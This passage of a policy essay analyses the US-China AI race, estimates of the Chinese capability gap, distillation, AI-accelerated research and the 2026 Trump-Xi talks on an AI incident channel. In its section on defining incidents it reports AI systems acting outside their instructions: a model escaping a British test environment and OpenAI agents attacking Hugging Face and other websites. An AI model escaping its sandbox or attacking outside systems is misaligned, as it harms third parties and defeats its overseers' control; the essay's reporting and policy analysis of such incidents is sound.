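Suppose complete safety would require a 12-month delay, the shorter of the times Amodei wants, and enmity is 1. A company one month ahead of its nearest rival could delay for only one of those months, and the chance of disaster would be 92 percent. If the American companies acted as one team with a seven-month lead over China, the chance of disaster would be 42 percent. If enmity between the two countries then fell to 0.5, the same lead would allow the full 12 months. These percentages are no more reliable than the invented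 inputs, but they show why Amodei puts coordination between companies ahead of an agreement with China, and why an agreement could still matter more than a longer lead.

Two of the model's other assumptions are doubtful. It assumes that the race ends when somebody wins, but so far labs have released competing AI systems every few months and the race has continued. That could change if recursive self-improvement gave one lab a lead that nobody could close. The model also assumes that each team's capability is independent of the others', but Chinese labs learn a great deal from American ones and would have less to learn if American labs slowed down.

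### How far behind are Chinese models?

Several groups have tried to measure the capability gap, but they measure different things. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses that index to compare the best open-weight model with the best closed one. It also makes its own estimate from METR's tests, which measure the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses Artificial Analysis's index to find, for each open model, the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as well. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives Epoch AI's average gap between Chinese and American models.

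The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* describes private tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro run by an American agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Percentages come from ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), which reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis, and from China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

| Source | Comparison | Gap |
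|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and public closed models, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Mozilla, using Epoch AI's index | Best open and best closed model, 1 September 2026 | 5 points (average gap 8 points, or about 4 months) |
| Mozilla, using METR's tests | Open and closed models | about 4.4 months |
| ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI | Chinese and American models | about 7 months on average |
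| The Decoder, on CAISI's tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models | about 8 months |
| ChinaTechNews | Chinese and American models, June 2026 | 6 percent |
| China Daily | Chinese and American models, October 2026 | around 3 percent |

Percentages are the least useful measure of the gap between American and Chinese models. On the voting site Arena, DeepSeek's R1 came within 0.4 percent of the leading American model in February 2025, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap*. Raschka puts the same model 130 days behind. Arena's scores have no natural zero, so adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink any percentage gap without changing any votes. ByteDance's 39-point deficit in March meant voters would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time.

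The measured gap also grows by a day every day until the next release, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Raschka's method leaves out closed Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max. Open models still represent China fairly well, since the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Public benchmarks probably overstate the abilities of Chinese models. DeepSeek presented V4 as roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, though V4 nearly matched the best American models in mathematics. The Decoder notes that CAISI is a government agency with a likely political agenda, and Artificial Analysis's index didn't show the widening gap that CAISI described. But developers can tune a model to public tests, which they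 can't do with private ones.

The choice of benchmark can also create an apparent trend. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging all models by one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. Once the leading models get nearly everything right on an old test, trailing models can catch up on it while falling behind on newer, harder work.

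All these comparisons use models that the public can buy. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often wait months to release their strongest models, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. The American lead is therefore probably three to eight months for public models and somewhat longer for unreleased ones. China would need longer than that to catch up because the best models keep improving, and ByteDance's founder doesn't expect his company to reach the frontier before 2029.

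### Would Chinese labs slow down too?

If Chinese progress were independent of American progress, Amodei's rule would be easy to apply. If American labs went at half their usual speed for a year, they would lose six months of progress, and a Chinese industry that started seven months behind would end the year about one month behind.

ChinaTalk argues that the United States would lose less by slowing down, because Chinese labs rely partly on American progress. It compares them to a cyclist who saves a lot of energy by riding close behind another. Chinese labs train their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation), copy methods that have already worked and buy training material that has become cheaper. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead.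 Distillation closes about half of that gap. The effect of the other copying is harder to estimate, and there is little evidence even on distillation.

These figures imply that slowing down by using less compute would shrink the American lead by less than it might seem. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so if it gives a 13-month lead, each doubling adds a little over three months. If the American labs gave up half their compute, they would lose about three months of that lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, written in November 2025, estimated that a tenfold advantage gives a lead of one to two years, so each doubling would add about four to seven months. At seven months per doubling, giving up half the compute would erase most of the public lead.

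Holding back finished models might do even less to help China catch up. If American labs kept each model private for an extra six months while they tested it, Chinese labs would have to wait six months longer to learn from it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* similarly argues that pacing in general would leave Chinese companies with weaker American models to distil or steal. *America First* suggests that the United States could slow down alone because it is the only country that can produce a frontier model.

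Under Amodei's own measures, a later American slowdown would do less to slow Chinese labs. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic's new safeguards have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent, by the company's early estimate. If this lasts, Chinese labs will fall further behind, but they will also depend less on what American labs release.

### Strength that doesn't reach the frontier

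Zilan Qian, whose doubts about China's data advantage apply to ByteDance, thinks people in the American debate treat all of China's strengths as signs that it could take the lead in frontier models. In her view, some of these strengths contribute little to the frontier, and others concern what happens after somebody has built a model.

Talent is one example. China trains many engineers, and a few well-known researchers have returned from the United States. But of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of what American labs do, and a shortage of chips limits how many ideas their researchers can test. Qian also notes that DeepSeek had only a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, but this comparison is selective, since ByteDance's Seed has about 2,000 people. The 2019 group also excludes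 today's graduates, who may never leave China. Even if China had more researchers, though, its shortage of chips would still limit them.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry consumes almost two-thirds of it. Qian adds that Americans have more electricity per person, which seems irrelevant because a data centre's needs don't depend on how much other people use. Her stronger argument is that power is useless for AI without chips. Cheap electricity makes it easier to run inefficient Chinese chips, but it doesn't give China more of them.

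Chinese models' share of revenue on OpenRouter is probably well below their share of use, because their prices are very low. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most-used models on the platform in August were open-weight, and seven of those were Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Closed providers took 96 percent of the revenue from models on the platform between May and September 2025. The periods differ, so the Chinese share of revenue may have grown since. ByteDance also says that Doubao's huge audience has not given it feedback as useful as its American rivals get.

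Qian warns against treating plans for AI diffusion as achievements. Beijing's adoption targets are plans, and even if industry met them in full, they would measure how many factories use AI, which is weak evidence of whether China can train the next frontier model.

### Winning without the best model

The strongest reply to Qian is that China may not need the best model. Astral Codex Ten divides the race into compute, models and applications, and describes a Chinese "fast follow" strategy. China would spend about ten years catching up in chips and accept models one or two years behind in the meantime. It would use its manufacturing strength to put those models into robots, drones and weapons before the United States did the same with better ones.

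The strategy could bring revenue if cheap models attract customers to the cloud data centres of companies such as Alibaba. It already brings some influence, because scientists around the world build their work on Qwen. The strongest case for it is military, because a target-recognition program that runs on a cheap drone may matter more in a war than a model that can prove theorems, and China makes most of the world's small drones.

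Amodei gives AI-driven drones as his example of how China could dominate democracies. But as Bauschard points out, drones also depend on minerals, factories, supply chains and trained units. China would keep much of its advantage in these even if American labs trained models at full speed, so the example is a weak reason to hurry. If who gains from AI depends on how widely they use it, the United States would lose less by giving up part of its lead in frontier models. Delaying releases would be different, because American companies and armed forces would also have to wait for better models.

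The reply therefore supports the claim that America must not slow down only if the best model also matters a great deal. Having the best model would matter that much if AI could soon do most of the work of improving itself. According to Astral Codex Ten, China chose its strategy because its leaders don't really believe in recursive self-improvement. That may be true of officials, but several Chinese labs name AGI as their goal.

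### When AI speeds up AI research

The strongest evidence that self-improvement has begun comes from Anthropic. On 5 November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, using the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which could help other developers to speed up. The estimate is also for well-specified tasks, the kind AI handles best.

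If the estimate is right, an American lead could grow without help from consumer markets. The acceleration comes from strong internal models, skilled researchers and the compute to run experiments. Doubao's hundreds of millions of users don't directly provide any of these. ByteDance's profits could pay for more compute, but American export controls limit what it can buy.

Whether open models catch up with closed ones depends heavily on whether the acceleration lasts. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. If closed models instead doubled every 2.75 months, twice as fast as Mozilla estimates, the tasks they can complete would go from 1.7 times as long as those open models can complete to about 4.2 times as long within a year. The gap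 in time would grow only from 4.4 to 5.7 months, because closed models would improve more each month, so a gap measured in months can understate how much the gap in ability has grown.

So far the public record doesn't show American labs pulling away. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release and K3.1 Pro was 64. These figures don't measure any lead that Anthropic or OpenAI has in unreleased models, but such a lead can shrink once the lab releases the model and others learn from it. According to The Decoder, Chinese developers also report that their models are speeding up their research. They probably gain less because they start from weaker models and have less compute, but nobody has published a comparable estimate for a Chinese lab.

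A growing lead would give Amodei more room to slow down under his own rule. But American labs would get that lead through the same self-improvement he wants to restrain, and they would have to allow it to continue in order to gain the time they planned to spend on safety. The lead could also frighten Beijing. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, that Chinese leaders who thought American companies were close to AGI might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI before the advantage became permanent.

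## The US-China talks on AI in 2026

Amodei's plan ends with agreements between democratic and authoritarian governments. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and AI came up each time. The firmest results came in September, when both governments published a commitment to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents.

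### From Beijing to Washington

After the Beijing summit, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed AI guardrails. When a reporter asked what kind, he said "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Next Web. The two countries did not sign an AI framework at the summit. Washington had just cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, but no chips had shipped.

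The two governments had gone further in 2024. Their officials met in Geneva that May to discuss the risks of AI, and in November Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House included that statement in its written account.

Reuters reported on 21 July 2026 that a new official dialogue was planned, according to Asia Times (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then raised AI with China's trade negotiators. Bessent proposed to Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, the weekend before the September summit, that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents. Both sides were worried about cyberattacks, biological misuse, failures of autonomous systems and threats to infrastructure, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue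 within the trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Because trade negotiators meet often, they can discuss AI regularly, but a dispute over tariffs could interrupt the dialogue.

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's list of results, which includes a China-US AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November, and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. The White House text, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is almost identical but calls the technology "super intelligence". The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use that term. China's list doesn't mention this agreement and uses "AI" throughout.

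Neither government explained what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would use it. Before the summit, Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) had described AI as the top agenda item because of fears of catastrophe. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi hadn't spent much time on AI and had mostly discussed its new name. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he also said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He said it led China by at least a year, but most public measurements put the lead at three to eight months.

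### Shenzhen and the chip rule

On 10 November Bessent said he wanted the two countries to use the dialogue to compare their experience of testing models before release, keep humans in control and warn each other directly of serious incidents, according to Minh Phương (2026), in *Trung Quốc*. Three days later China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, urged American visitors in Beijing to turn the leaders' understandings into policy, and objected to defining security too broadly.

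On 16 November, shortly before Trump left for Asia, the Commerce Department released its rule on rented chips. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* attributes the timing to a public outcry over Nvidia's sales to firms suspected of passing chips on to China. In its view, the administration wanted to calm the outcry without antagonising Beijing too much. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, but the meeting went ahead.

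In China's account, given in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". In Xinhua's Chinese report, Trump names "super intelligence", farm products and energy as areas for cooperation, while Xi speaks of AI. The report mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel, but the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, which could include both. If the promised November exchange was the Shenzhen meeting itself, as The Korea Times had understood, it produced very little in writing.

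The day after the meeting, Trump told reporters at the White House that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", but *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports no details of them. Bessent told CNBC the same day that the leaders had reached an understanding on military AI, which he counted among the trip's major achievements (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding.

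Bessent also described the understanding in two ways that don't mean the same thing. He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". A small drone that patrols a road and chooses its own targets would break the first version every time it attacked. Under the second, one drone attacking one lorry might not count as a major action, although a thousand drones doing so probably would. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has said where the line is or how anyone would monitor it.

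The understanding is broader than the 2024 one on nuclear weapons but much less firm. It came seven weeks after the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Bessent didn't say what the new command would have to give up.

### China's position in its own documents

Xi set out China's position in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. China Daily published the full text as *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026). He discussed openness, including open source, before risk. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", a phrase he used again at the White House in September and in Shenzhen. He also asked countries to "forestall loss of control". But he proposed no limit on the training or release of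 powerful models, and said China wanted AI to advance "with both speed and stability".

The speech also criticised the United States without naming it. Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others, which is how Beijing describes American chip controls. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, Irene Zhang finds that the themes match those of Chinese documents since about 2022, with somewhat more about safety. Jordan Schneider compares the speech to the one Xi gave at Davos in 2017, which praised open trade shortly before China put economic pressure on South Korea. He doubts that China would stand by the speech if a Chinese model proved really dangerous.

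The day before the speech, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). By August China counted 38 founding members, none of them from the G7 or the European Union. According to Anna Sytnik in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, each member has one vote, and the council decides by a two-thirds majority if it can't reach consensus. She writes that the organisation deals only with civilian AI and has no permanent body of independent experts and no compulsory arbitration. She adds that the agreement doesn't cap how much of the organisation's money can come from one donor.

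WAICO therefore couldn't police a deal between Washington and Beijing, even if the United States joined. It seems better suited to training officials, agreeing on technical standards and helping poorer countries obtain AI. China has promised developing countries 5,000 places on training programmes over five years. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* argues that the organisation can shape how countries use AI without authority over them. That seems right, since a ministry whose officials learn AI on Chinese systems is more likely to buy them.

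Two later documents are more specific about danger. On 3 November, China's planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The same month, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, could threaten human survival.

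Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the Qiushi essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The party uses Qiushi to explain its thinking to its own officials, so the essay is harder to dismiss as diplomacy than a speech to foreign guests. But it doesn't commit any ministry to anything.

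### What an agreement would need

The two governments would first have to agree on what they mean by control. "Controllability" is a constant theme of Chinese AI policy, but DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* notes that the term can refer to political control or cybersecurity, among other things. An American official probably takes "human control" to mean that AI doesn't escape its operators, while a Chinese regulator could also mean that a chatbot doesn't criticise the Communist Party.

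"Incident" is just as open. Three events of 2026 show how much depends on the definition.

| Event | AI acted outside its instructions | Outsiders were attacked |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research model attacks Hugging Face | Yes | Yes |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 breaks out of a British test environment | Yes | No |
| Hackers use DeepSeek's model in 14 countries | No | Yes |

If an incident has to meet both tests, only the American case counts. If either test is enough, all three count, and Beijing would have to report attacks by people who downloaded a Chinese model, even though it can't observe those people. Each government therefore has a reason to prefer the definition that is more embarrassing for the other.

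A government also can't report what its companies haven't told it. Some disclosure is voluntary. After OpenAI's agents hacked into several websites, including an Australian government portal, other labs reported similar incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). In China, Zhang suspects that the internet regulator is in close contact with the labs, whatever the formal rules require. Her colleague Lily Ottinger heard from Chinese researchers that they make models exactly as safe as the law demands and don't think about safety beyond that. If Ottinger is right, China won't share much through the channel until a law requires its labs to report incidents. The legislation that the planning agency has promised could do that.

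The most valuable message between the two governments would probably be a short one. If an American company's runaway AI agents attacked a Chinese power grid, the attack might look like the work of the US military. A call within the hour could explain that it was an accident and tell Chinese engineers how to block the traffic. The call would only help if Beijing believed the caller, which is a reason for officials to get to know each other beforehand. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) says that the two governments need to talk regularly.

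Verification is the hardest part, and how hard it is depends on what the countries promise. Suppose they agreed to declare every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure in China's draft export controls. A run of that size would occupy about 33,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days at 40 percent of their rated speed. With servers and cooling, the chips would draw roughly 50 megawatts. A site that large is hard to hide, but satellite images can't show whether its chips are training a model or ranking videos. Inspectors would need records from the chips, or at least from the operator. A company could also divide the work among several smaller sites. Chinese companies that own smuggled chips have an extra reason to keep inspectors out.

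A promise to keep humans in charge of weapons is much harder to check. A drone that waits for a person's approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update can quickly turn one into the other. So verification would work best for the size of training runs, which neither government has offered to limit, and worst for the military understanding that Bessent described.

### Similar products, rival makers

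Chinese and American companies sell the public similar AI products, which makes some parts of the talks easier. Both countries have chatbots that lonely people depend on, cars whose drivers stop watching the road, and agents that a malicious message can hijack. California's and China's rules on companion chatbots already overlap, though nobody negotiated the overlap. Officials could compare crash reports or agree on a standard form for reporting agent failures without giving away secrets, because anyone can buy the products and test them.

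Open-weight models also help because foreign officials can test them, as British and American officials did with Kimi K3. Chinese testers have much less access to closed American models such as Claude. If Bessent's exchange on testing happens, it could begin with methods for checking ordinary chatbots and agents, which both sides have plenty of experience with.

The same companies are rivals in all work on frontier AI. After the dispute over distillation, Anthropic is unlikely to want to show Chinese labs how it tests for dangerous abilities, because a good test of whether a model can break into a bank is also a guide to training one that can. Trump told reporters in September that he was "not looking to open it up" to China because a country in the lead doesn't share.

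Governments also treat ordinary products as security threats. A detailed report on how a car's software failed could contain some of the same data that led Washington to restrict Chinese cars. Officials' public statements don't help either. In the CNBC interview, Bessent said that "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models". The attack on Hugging Face shows that he is wrong. His claim is also awkward because he proposed the incident channel and may one day have to use it to report an American accident.

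### How much the talks are worth

Sceptics can point out that neither government has published anything that obliges it to change what it does. Before the September summit, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) predicted little agreement in *AI Safety*, and the published results were a promise to talk and a channel without rules. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* calls the Shenzhen pledges symbolic and describes two hardening blocs, WAICO and the American-led Pax Silica, a group for securing AI supply chains. GZERO Media expects Congress to add more export controls to the annual defence bill.

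One reason for hope is that the talks have continued despite all this. China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States in July 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan, but in November 2026 it objected to the chip rule and still went ahead with a meeting with Trump three days later. Analysts told CBS News that the September steps were important because they set up working groups that could stop disputes from escalating. Trump's language has also softened a little. Before the September summit he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). After Shenzhen he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

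Some countries work with both blocs. Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO, although Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that it could expel Pax Silica members that join WAICO. Australia signed a Pax Silica declaration in November and agreed days later to hold its own dialogue with China on AI safety.

The sceptics are probably right that the talks won't slow frontier AI development, since neither leader has offered to slow it and Trump has repeatedly ruled it out. The optimists have the stronger case on accidents, because the two countries could set up a warning channel without trusting each other's intentions or giving up any capability. Before the G20 summit in Florida in December, which Xi is due to attend, the two governments could at least agree which office will staff each end of the channel and during what hours.
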